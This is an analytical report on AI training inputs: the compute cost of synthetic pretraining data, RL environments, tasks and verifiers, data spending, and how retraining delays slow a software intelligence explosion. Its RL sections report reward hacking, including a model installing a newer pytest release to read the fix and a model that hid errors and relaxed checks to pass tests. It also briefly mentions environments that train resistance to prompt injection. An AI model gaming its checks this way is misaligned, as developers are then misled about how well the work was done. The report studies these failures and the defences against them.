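If the generator and the student are the same size and the filter accepts one token in ten, each usable token takes 20N FLOP to generate and 6N FLOP to train on. Generation then accounts for about 77 per cent of the compute, and the developer uses 4.3 times as much compute per token as with text that doesn't have to be generated. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

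| Generator and filter | Production cost per usable token | Production's share of compute | Total cost relative to free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as student, everything accepted | 2N | 25% | 1.3× |
| Same size, 1 in 10 accepted | 20N | 77% | 4.3× |
| Same size, 1 in 10 accepted by a judge of equal size | 40N | 87% | 7.7× |
| Same size, 1 in 100 accepted | 200N | 97% | 34× |
| A tenth of the student's size, 1 in 10 accepted | 2N | 25% | 1.3× |

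In the third row, a second model reads every draft, which takes as much compute as writing it. A developer can also use less compute per token by training on the text more than once. With four passes over the accepted text, the 20N in the example becomes 5N per token processed, or 45 per cent of compute.

Developers use much less compute when they only rewrite existing text. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by an Nvidia researcher, applies the same formula to Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens. A 12-billion-parameter model generated 1.9 trillion of those tokens, which took about 4.6 × 10^22 operations, or 15 per cent of the number needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole dataset. The calculation assumes that the developers kept all the generated text.

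Tramel also estimates that running a generator of this size on Nvidia's H100 chips costs $46 to $87 per billion tokens. If the price rises in proportion to size, producing 15 trillion usable tokens with a 100-billion-parameter generator and a filter that accepts one token in ten would cost about $60 million to $110 million. Meta used the same number of tokens for Llama 3. Tramel expects the price to fall about tenfold with each new generation of chips.

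### When a data limit becomes a compute cost

A synthetic token may teach a model less than a new human one. Let w be its value relative to a human token, so that w = 0.5 means two synthetic tokens are worth one human token. The full cost of replacing one human token is then

(2N_g/y + 6N) / w

In the example with equal sizes and one token in ten accepted, a w of 0.5 doubles the compute required from 26N to 52N, which is 8.7 times the compute required to train on free text.

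Synthetic text can also be worth more than ordinary web text. In another of Tramel's examples, 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb, a synthetic dataset, brought a model to the same accuracy as 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a collection of mostly web text, so w was almost 8. Generating the synthetic text with an 8-billion-parameter model and training on it took 17 per cent of the compute needed to train on RedPajama. Tramel recommends carefully filtering the source pages before rewriting them, so part of the advantage may come from better sources.

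Whether synthetic data removes the limit on training data depends on how its value changes as a developer generates more of it. With H human tokens and S synthetic tokens, the data term in the loss law becomes b/(H + wS)^q, where w is the value of a synthetic token relative to a human one. If w stays constant, the data term can fall to zero as S grows. Compute is then a perfect substitute for human text because it replaces the text at a constant rate, though using compute may cost more. A forecaster could represent this by dividing compute by a constant such as 4.3, which delays the forecast progress without capping it. If w falls so fast that wS levels off, the limit remains but is higher.

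How w behaves depends partly on the information available to the generator. A model that rewrites a page can take facts from it, but a model writing from memory can only use what it has learned or can work out. Its output can help a student model that has seen less text, but adds few new facts for one that has already learned as much as the generator.

A filter can make the accepted text better than the generator's usual output. If a generator solves 10 per cent of a set of problems, and the filter accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones, about 91 per cent of the accepted answers are right. On harder problems, where the generator succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, the same filter accepts slightly more wrong answers than right ones, and each accepted right answer takes ten times as many attempts. If the generator never succeeds, more compute does not help. Accurate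 filters are easiest to build for code and mathematics, where a program can check the result.

The text also has to be varied. According to Tramel, the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 found that training once on ten different rewrites of a text worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that mixing synthetic documents with synthetic questions and answers about the same material taught a model more than the documents alone. With such mixtures, scores kept rising up to 700 million training tokens. In the extreme case, models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output, with no human text added, lose rare content and become more and more uniform, which researchers call model collapse.

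### Mixing human and synthetic text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with three kinds of synthetic text, all generated by a 7-billion-parameter model: web pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedia-like prose, web pages turned into questions and answers, and textbook chapters based on keywords.

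The researchers fitted scaling laws to each data mixture. For models with 1 billion parameters, laws fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens with an average error of 0.4 per cent.

Used alone, none of the synthetic types worked much better than web text, and textbooks were notably worse. Mixtures of synthetic and web text did better. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was about 30 per cent. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5 per cent in small runs and rose in larger ones.

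The speed-up does not include the compute used to generate the synthetic text. The 7-billion-parameter generator uses 14 billion operations to write one token, and training a 1-billion-parameter student on that token takes 6 billion. If a third of the training text is synthetic, generation raises total compute by 78 per cent, which reduces the speed-up to about 3 to 6 times. The reduction is smaller for larger students.

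These experiments are only indirect evidence about a data shortage, because the models trained on web text alone had as much of it as they needed. The web text was also unfiltered, so part of the gain probably came from cleaning it up, and a developer who already filters carefully would gain less. Kang and colleagues also found that as models grew, mixtures with two-thirds synthetic text became slightly less attractive and adding textbooks helped slightly less.

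In a comparison of Llama 3 generators, the model with 8 billion parameters wrote better training text than the one with 3 billion. The one with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion model, and its encyclopedia-style rewrites were worse. So a generator used for rewriting does not have to grow with the student. An 8-billion-parameter generator that rewrites text for a 100-billion-parameter student adds less than 3 per cent to the compute, as long as the developer keeps all its output. A generator can add far more compute when it has to solve problems near the limit of its ability, because the filter then rejects most of its output.

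### Getting more from a fixed dataset

The group that had studied ensembles simulated a shortage of human text in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text, with or without rewrites of it. The best loss was 3.55 without rewrites and 3.41 with 32 rewrites of each document, an improvement equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. Further rewrites seemed unlikely to add much.

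The group got more from the same documents by joining related pieces of text into "megadocs". Placing all 32 rewrites of a document before the original raised the gain to 1.64-fold. Splitting each document into sections and inserting generated reasoning that led from one section to the next raised it to 1.80-fold. The gains from both methods also showed fewer signs of levelling off.

The 32 rewrites behind these gains come to about 3.7 billion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model wrote them. By the compute formula, generating them takes about 165 times as much compute as training the student once on the original text. The generator had also learned from far more text than the student, so some of its knowledge may have reached the student through the rewrites. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain.

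Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used RL to train a generator that writes pretraining text for a student model. They rewarded the generator for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and covering material the student had not yet learned. Whenever the student stopped improving, they updated the generator and produced another batch. They tested the method on students with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, giving each a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text.

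They measured each method by the number of new human tokens that would have given the same average score on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning. Adding synthetic text was equivalent to 3.4 to 5.2 times as many new tokens as repetition was. The 2-billion-parameter model had 4 billion human tokens. Repeating them gave the same score as 22 billion new tokens would have, and adding synthetic text gave the same score as 74 billion. Training the generator and producing the text took 27 per cent of computing time for the smallest student and 19 per cent for the 1.1-billion-parameter one.

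Training the generator with RL also raised the share of its questions and answers that were faithful to the source from 35 to 96 per cent. If a perfect filter removed the unfaithful ones, the compute needed per faithful token would fall from 5.7N_g to 2.1N_g, not counting the RL itself. When Yu and Xiong left out the faithfulness reward, the gain for the smallest student fell from 5.2-fold to 2.1-fold.

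The generator had been trained on much more text than the students, so the researchers also tried one built from the smallest student. The gain was still 4.8-fold. This suggests that most of the gain does not depend on a more knowledgeable generator, although outside models still judged the output. However, the measure may favour synthetic text, because the tests are mostly questions and much of the generated text is in question-and-answer format.

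Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are much less optimistic about large models. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on original text plus either repeats or paraphrases, and estimated w for each. In their fitted law, the total value of the added text levels off at a multiple of the original dataset, and this multiple falls as models grow. The table shows the multiples calculated from their fit at 20 tokens per parameter.

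| Parameters | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 datasets | 35 datasets |
| 100 million | 8 | 7 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

If the last row is right, paraphrases add almost nothing for a 7-billion-parameter model, however many the developer generates. But that row is extrapolated from models less than a tenth that size. It also conflicts with the earlier experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which models with up to 9 billion parameters gained far more from repetition.

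The result probably also depends on how the paraphrases were made. Qin and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, four fixed styles and at most 16 versions of each document. For a 2-billion-parameter model with only 2 tokens per parameter, as in Yu and Xiong's largest experiment, their law implies that repeating a dataset makes it worth at most 7 times its size, and paraphrasing it at most 6 times. Yu and Xiong measured a similar 5 times for repetition, but 18 times with their trained generator. The two groups measured value differently, one by loss and the other by test scores, but the gap between 6 and 18 suggests that better generation methods can raise the limit considerably.

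None of these experiments settles whether w holds up at the frontier. The largest student in the tests with a fixed dataset had 2 billion parameters, and in most of those tests the synthetic data was written by a model trained on far more text. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no better model to copy from, so new information has to come from the filter, longer reasoning, or real-world results.

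### How much research compute goes into data

AI companies do not publish how much they spend on compute for generating data, but their total research spending could include a lot of it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models they released.

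| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, models that the companies never released, and synthetic data, in unknown proportions. Suppose a company generated all its training text with a model as large as the one being trained, and kept one token in ten. Generating the text would take 3.3 times as much compute as the final training runs. For OpenAI, that would be about 32 per cent of R&D compute, which is possible. For MiniMax, it would be 75 per cent, leaving almost nothing for experiments, so MiniMax probably did not produce most of its text this way. Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would have been a cheaper source.

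These shares are rough estimates. The OpenAI figure is based on documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also guessed that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years. The percentages measure spending rather than computing operations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do.

Anthropic's more recent figures fit the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. Kaplan gives 10^26 operations as the upper limit for training most of the 2026 models. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip prices and efficiency, a training run of that size costs about $120 million to $560 million, or 3 to 14 per cent of the 2025 spending.

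The compute of the final run can therefore be a poor guide to what a model cost to develop. If a company spends more on generating text and less on each final run, T falls while capability rises, and the difference appears as growth in software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of R&D spending between people, data, experiments and AI-assisted research among the biggest unknowns that AI companies could resolve by publishing data.

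### An economy with cheap but error-prone data

*Generative AI Meets Data Quality* (Chang, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses a growth model to study what happens when whole industries rely on generated data. Firms in the model use data to make goods. AI-generated data is cheap but causes errors, while "producer data", which comes from real production, costs more and makes errors less likely.

The simplest version of their model has only AI-generated data. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with those used above, its stock G grows according to

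dG/dt = ψMG^ζ − κG

M is the number of people working at the AI firm, ψ is their productivity, and κ is the rate at which data becomes outdated. The exponent ζ, between 0 and 1, measures how much existing data helps to create more. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the workforce eventually quadruples the stock of data, which is why generating data takes little labour in this model. But the data stock's long-run growth rate is n/(1 − ζ), where n is the population growth rate. If ζ is 0.5 and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, the data stock grows by only 2 per cent a year.

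More data makes workers more productive, but a share e of the economy's products fails in each period because of errors. Output falls by more than e, because the remaining products cannot fully replace the missing ones. If e is 10 per cent and the elasticity of substitution between products is 4, output falls by 13 per cent.

In the full version, the error rate depends on the ratio of producer data to AI-generated data. Chang and colleagues find that competing firms use less of both kinds than would be best for the economy. They suggest that governments could limit the use of AI-generated data or require firms to combine it with real data, using taxes and subsidies to move workers into producing the kind in short supply.

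The economic model's dependence on a ratio resembles Kang and colleagues' finding that moderate shares of synthetic text work best. But generated data always increases errors in the economic model, whereas a moderate amount of rewritten text lowered the loss in the training experiments. The economic model also assumes that labour, not compute, produces the data, and it doesn't let the firm spend resources on filtering out errors. In a takeoff model, AI systems could do the work of the people at the AI firm, so population growth would no longer limit the supply of generated data. The error rate would then matter more, and it would depend on how accurately developers can check what their models produce.

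## Reinforcement learning environments and verifiers as the scarce input

Accurate checking matters even more in RL than in generating text, because the model learns directly from the verifier's scores. To scale up RL, developers need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model, and verifiers that score attempts reliably. In some fields, mainly programming, software can now produce both for a few dollars or less. In other fields, developers still depend heavily on human experts, and it is unclear how far skills learned in one field carry over to others.

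### From a task to a weight update

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe an RL environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds an instruction and a verifier to the environment. People in the industry use these words loosely and often call the combination an environment.

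In one kind of programming task, the starting state is a copy of a software project from just before its developers fixed a bug. The instruction describes the bug, and the model has tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The verifier is a set of tests. Some fail because of the bug and should pass after a correct repair, while the rest already pass and should still pass afterward.

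Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, each in a fresh copy of the project, and four of them pass every test. Those four get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0, so the average is 0.25. The training program subtracts this average from each reward, giving each success an "advantage" of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Many developers also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards (0.43 here), which gives 1.73 and −0.58.

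The program then adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens in the successful attempts become more likely and tokens in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If most of the successful attempts began by reproducing the bug, the model becomes slightly more likely to start that way next time, without anyone having to show it a correct repair.

### What more compute can supply

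More compute allows more attempts, but the model learns from a task only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If all 16 attempts at a task get the same reward, every advantage is zero. A model that solves a task 2 per cent of the time has a 28 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and a 73 per cent chance in 64. If it solves the task 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance in 64 attempts is only 6 per cent.

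Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the success rate reaches about 70 per cent, a developer might drop the task for harder ones. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, began with 10,000 synthetic tasks and kept about 2,000. Its filters removed tasks without a demonstrated solution and tasks that the current model always or never solved.

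Extra attempts can make a bad verifier more harmful. Suppose 15 honest attempts fail and one passes the tests by copying a published fix from the internet. The copied attempt gets an advantage of 0.94 and each honest one gets −0.06, so training teaches the model to copy, which is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment.

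Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes cases in which the model cheated. In one, while repairing an old version of the testing tool pytest, the model installed a newer release and read the fix there. Xiaomi cut off network access, deleted leftover files that revealed solutions, and had another AI agent search each environment for remaining loopholes until it found none. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout the final run.

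Developers can use compute to do some of this checking. Xiaomi used 12.7 per cent of the larger model's RL budget on AI graders, which inspected the code and compared attempts with one another. For many programming tasks, an AI auditor also read four attempts and looked for correct solutions that the tests had rejected or wrong ones that they had accepted. This works when the auditor can find the relevant evidence in the files, which is much easier for a program than for a business strategy.

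### How performance grows with RL compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study RL, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 maths problems. The success rate on held-out problems, P, followed an S-shaped curve:

P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (T_half/T_RL)^z)

P₀ is the success rate before RL, T_RL is the RL compute, and T_half is the compute that produces half of the possible gain. The exponent z sets how steep the curve is, and P_max is its ceiling. For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results over the next 50,000.

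More compute in these experiments meant more passes over the same problems, so the ceiling partly reflects how much a model can learn from one set of problems. The ceiling also depends on the model and the training method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same problems, and a larger model had a higher ceiling.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) fitted a power law with no ceiling to similar experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The power law and the S-curve each fit their own data well, but they give very different forecasts. With a power law, enough compute removes almost all errors, while with an S-curve, progress stops until the developer finds new tasks or better methods. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared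 a curve with a ceiling and one without, and found that how well early results predicted later ones depended on the training mixture and the test. Epoch AI has warned that there is little public data on RL scaling.

Repetition seems to do less harm in RL than in pretraining. Tan and colleagues kept the total number of problems processed constant and varied how often each one was repeated. Repeating a set 25 times worked about as well as using a set 25 times larger once, although the model overfitted at 100 repeats. In Chai and Xiong's pretraining experiments, repeated text could lose much of its value within a few passes. Repetition probably does less harm in RL because the model writes a new solution each time and never sees the correct answer.

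### A data term for RL

None of the forecasting models described so far has a term for RL tasks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides most of what such a term would need. He, Chen and colleagues trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and separately varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate and gave each input its own term, as in the Chinchilla law. The table shows what their exponents for an 8-billion-parameter model imply.

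| Input | Exponent | Effect of doubling the input on its loss term | Increase needed to halve the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | −25% | 5.4× |
| Tasks | 0.26 | −16% | 14× |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | −7% | 550× |

The exponents differed somewhat between models and fields, but they ranked in the same order in all 21 settings. More compute mostly increases the number of attempts, which has the lowest returns.

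A forecaster could combine the two groups' results by letting the ceiling of the S-curve depend on the supply of environments and tasks:

ln(1/P_max) = c₀ + c₁X^(−0.41) + c₂J^(−0.26)

X measures variety as the number of environments that differ in their tools or rules. J accounts for difficulty by counting only the tasks that the current model solves sometimes but not always. The S-curve accounts for repetition, since more compute on the same tasks brings P closer to P_max but does not raise P_max. The constants c₀, c₁ and c₂ would have to come from experiments, and nobody has fitted this combined formula.

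Suppose P₀ is 30 per cent, z is 1 and the developer starts with T_half of RL compute. The three terms on the right start at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. All these values are invented.

| RL compute | Success with today's environments and tasks | Success with ten times as many of both |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 42% | 51% |
| 10× | 53% | 68% |
| 100× | 55% | 72% |
| unlimited | 55% | 72% |

With today's environments, the second tenfold increase in compute adds only two percentage points. The formula probably overestimates the gain from adding tasks without adding environments, because He and colleagues found that extra tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments. T_half would probably also rise with the number of tasks, because the model has more to train on.

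J also falls when the AI model masters its tasks, so a takeoff model would need to include the rate at which new, harder tasks arrive. If AI progress became ten times faster, developers would use up tasks about ten times faster too.

### Returns to more variety

A new environment helps most if it differs substantially from the existing ones. In one test, He and colleagues compared 64 variants of a single software project with eight variants each of eight projects, so that both sets contained 64 programming environments. The success rate on unfamiliar projects was 18.0 per cent after training on one project and 26.1 per cent after training on eight. Changing only the content, such as giving the model another bug in the same project, helped about as little as adding attempts.

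*Agent-World* (2026), by researchers at Renmin University and ByteDance, used the largest published number of environments in such a test. Their agents searched the web for data on thousands of topics and built databases and tools around it. Going from no environments to 1,978 raised the average score on selected benchmarks from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent, with smaller gains after the first 500. A power law predicts diminishing returns of this kind.

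*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would have been smaller even if every environment had helped equally.

Variety can also make up for a smaller number of tasks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic problems of four types. The model trained on the synthetic set did better on maths tests, although neither set covered maths, and was more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten tries.

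### Transfer to tasks outside the training set

The number of environments needed to automate work across the economy depends on how much training in one field improves a model's performance in others. If practice at programming made a model better at everything, developers could rely on their large supply of programming tasks. If it helped only with programming, they would need separate environments for accounting, law and every other field.

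Results so far conflict on whether RL on maths improves performance in other domains. After RL on maths problems, Tan and colleagues' models improved on other maths tests but gained very little in programming and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems, and on many tests outside maths, one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues think RL mainly changes how often a model chooses each strategy it already has. If so, transfer depends on whether the new task needs the strategies that training favoured.

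Training on longer tasks with tools seems to carry over better to other tasks. Xiaomi's earlier *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that RL on programming tasks also improved performance on other tool-using tasks, maths and general reasoning. In *Rufus-Air*, training in synthetic office-style environments raised scores on two separate tests of tool use by 7.8 and 9.8 points. These tests still resemble the training tasks, because in both the model calls software tools and gets structured replies, so the gains are weaker evidence about work where the model has to interview a client or judge whether a research idea is promising.

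The quality of the environments also matters. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a small model trained in synthetic websites that AI verifiers had checked and repaired. The model did better on other web tests than models trained in the unrepaired versions. However, Forethought considers generalisation from RL "fairly limited".

### Prices, volumes and spending

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible for an unusually complex programming task. A website replica costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights raise the price four- to fivefold. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas, which would cost several million dollars at $20,000 each. OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

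Automatic generation is far cheaper. He et al. measured costs of 15 to 21 cents per synthetic task and about $4 per environment. Developers have used such methods on a large scale for published models. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an AI agent built 1,827 environments with their own tools, tasks and verification programs, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* mentions more than 100,000 programming tasks. These counts are hard to compare because one office environment can hold hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often holds one.

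The price gap matters most to developers with small budgets. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger MiMo-V2.6 model, using 1,568 tasks per training step. If the run lasted the 30 steps shown in the company's chart and never repeated a task, it used about 47,000 tasks, at about $55 of compute each. Buying that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $9 million to $94 million, 4 to 36 times the cost of the compute. Xiaomi bought some data from vendors but also built tasks automatically from public code, employees' requests and existing software.

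The largest AI companies, by contrast, spend far more on compute than on outside data. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue estimates that AI companies together spend about $7 billion a year on outside data vendors. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, has a rumoured revenue of $2 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure would be more than five times what the whole industry pays for outside data.

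The $7 billion leaves out the work AI companies do themselves to generate data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that this work takes about 20 per cent of the companies' compute, which would be billions of dollars at each of the largest.

DePue expects spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. He argues that free internet data is running out, that hard RL tasks are becoming scarce too, and that companies will have to invest about as much in data as in compute. Reaching $100 billion from $7 billion in four years means almost doubling every year. Compute spending has recently grown faster, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so on this path data's share of spending would fall at first. It could approach half only if compute spending grew much more slowly.

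Even a large rise in spending would not prove that data limits AI progress. Companies might spend $100 billion because each new dataset opens a profitable market, while AI research keeps progressing on tasks the companies generate themselves. The forecast is more informative about how much of the economy AI can automate, which DePue thinks depends directly on how fast companies collect data about the economy.

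### The case for human experts

Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, has made the most detailed economic argument for expensive, hand-built tasks. Its article *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that an attempt at a typical task will soon take 500,000 tokens. At a retail price of $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, the compute for each task would cost $480 in one training run, or $2,400 over five runs. The article concludes that buying a $100 task to use with $2,400 of compute would be a false economy, and predicts that AI companies will soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

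This argument assumes that a more expensive task teaches the model more. If an AI agent can write an equally good task for 20 cents, the high cost of compute is no reason to pay an expert. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain later reported were also below the forecast. In a later podcast, Mechanize itself said that RL needs so many environments that AI companies want large numbers of less expensive ones, but that they pay more per task for the tests their researchers use.

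Peter McIntyre, the chief executive of Trajectory Labs, thinks skilled people are the scarce input. His company builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system. This work needs red teamers, specialists who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and he told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He thinks scaling up too quickly would "just produce slop". Recordings of experts at work would not solve the shortage yet, because current methods need more structured material.

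Others in the industry disagree about where the difficulty lies. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy but managing them and checking their work is hard. For example, contractors may secretly use language models, and a hastily built copy of a website can be too faulty to train a model on. If management is the obstacle, better AI reviewers could ease it sooner than they could replace scarce experts.

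Mechanize and Trajectory Labs sell environments, so they have a commercial interest in the view that good ones require skilled labour. But their customers still buy these environments, despite a strong incentive to avoid paying for work their own models could do. This suggests that automatic methods fall short in at least some fields.

### Environments that models build themselves

The evidence for automatic generation is strongest in programming and software use. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) reports that several automatic methods needed 194 to 210 drafts and at most 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments. At the $15 per million tokens in Mechanize's calculation, the tokens would cost less than 50 cents per environment.

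Models can also set programming problems whose answers nobody has to write. A model writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the correct output. A second copy of the model then predicts the output, finds an input that gives a certain output, or reconstructs the program from examples. Three of the four problem types in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* have this form. When the same model both sets and solves the problems, this becomes self-play, the method that game-playing systems used to master chess and Go. Running the program guarantees a correct answer, but the problem may not teach a useful skill.

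He et al. measured how well synthetic data replaces real data in RL. With equal amounts of synthetic and real data, a synthetic environment from the best method was worth 0.71 real ones, synthetic tasks were worth 0.51 to 0.57, and synthetic attempts were worth 0.31 to 0.42. Self-play was the lowest of the nine methods. But they tested it as a source of extra attempts, so its low value is weak evidence about models that invent new programming problems.

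The researchers then replaced a growing share of the real data with synthetic data until success fell 5 per cent below the level with real data alone. For their example methods, this happened when about 90 per cent of environments, 77 per cent of tasks or 58 per cent of attempts were synthetic. They attribute this order to how directly something outside the model checks each kind of data. A synthetic environment is a program, so the computer runs it at every step, whereas a synthetic attempt reflects the model's own habits.

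If these proportions hold for larger models, ten real environments could support a set of about a hundred with little loss. That would greatly reduce the need for human work but not eliminate it. However, the experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

Most automatic methods also start from something people made. Xiaomi's agents turn human programmers' bug reports and code changes into tasks, and *Agent-World* starts from real software tools and industry documents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes agents that build and inspect tasks based on employees' sessions and public code. These methods use human expertise much more efficiently, but they cannot yet show whether AI could keep producing harder tasks once it surpasses the people whose work it draws on.

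### Cheap and expensive checking

Xiaomi's verifiers show how the difficulty of checking varies from field to field.

| Field | How the verifier scores an attempt | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Runs tests | Poor code can pass, and good code can fail |
| Reproducing security flaws | Compares the type and place of the crash with a confirmed report | Requires a known flaw |
| Office work | Checks files and databases by program, and the rest with an AI judge | The judge's criteria can be ambiguous, too strict or too lax |
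| Visual design | An AI judge compares several designs | There is no single correct answer |

About 68 per cent of Xiaomi's RL tasks were programming and 13 per cent were design. Security flaws are an especially convenient source of tasks because a public project has collected tens of thousands of confirmed examples. The verifier only has to match two facts from the crash report, so checking takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time.

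Even in programming, tests measure only part of what matters. When Xiaomi trained a model without its AI grader, the model increasingly hid errors and relaxed checks to pass the tests. With the grader, it made smaller, more precise changes. A forecast based on test results alone could therefore overstate how useful the model is to a company that has to maintain the code.

Checking is hardest when the result takes years to appear or depends on how people react. A verifier could score a business plan by whether the company succeeds, but waiting for that result gives very few training signals per year. An expert or an AI judge could score the plan immediately, but then the model learns to write plans that the judge rates highly. Simulating the market would be faster than waiting, if someone knows enough about customers and competitors to build a realistic simulation.

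A forecasting model with one pool of RL tasks would not capture these differences. A model could instead have a separate X and J for each field, along with a cost and a waiting time for each reliable score. The amount of transfer between fields would then determine how far cheap programming tasks could make up for shortages in other fields.

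## The time needed to retrain each new model

New tasks, cleaner text and better training algorithms improve an AI system only after its developer trains a model with them. If researchers at an AI company discover on Monday how to train with half the compute, the model they use on Tuesday still has the same parameters. The simplest growth law omits this delay. It sets research labour equal to KA, so a rise in software efficiency (A) immediately makes the AI researchers more productive.

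Some improvements take effect immediately. If a new program runs an existing model on half as many chips, the company can run twice as many copies straight away. But improvements to data nearly always have little effect until a model is trained on them. A thousand expertly solved chemistry problems, for example, do little for a model before then, apart from the few that fit into a prompt.

### Five doublings become six

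Tom Davidson estimated the effect of this delay in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025). He measured acceleration by how many times software must double before software progress becomes twice as fast. In the growth law, the growth rate of software, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), so the number of doublings is 1/(λ − β). Without retraining, his rough median estimate is five doublings, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

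A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), shows where the figure of five comes from. It assumes λ = 0.3 and r = 2.5, so β is 0.12 and the number of doublings is 1/(0.3 − 0.12), or 5.6. The λ is low partly because the compute for experiments stays fixed. An r of 2.5 is close to the paper's median for the cases in which progress accelerates. The median for all cases is only 1.2, and with that value the pace would double after 20 doublings.

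Davidson then added a training run to each cycle of improvement. For the whole cycle to take half as long, both research time and training time have to halve. Five doublings of software halve the research time, and a sixth halves the training time. The developer uses the sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the operations, which takes half the time on the same chips. Normally it would use that gain in efficiency to train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Acceleration therefore takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20 per cent longer.

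The same reasoning adds one doubling in every case, so it matters most when acceleration would have been fast.

| Assumption | Doublings without retraining | Doublings with retraining | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.3, r = 1.2 | 20 | 21 | 5% |
| Davidson's median | 5 | 6 | 20% |
| Chan and colleagues' λ and β | 2.6 | 3.6 | 39% |
| Davidson's aggressive case | 1 | 2 | 100% |

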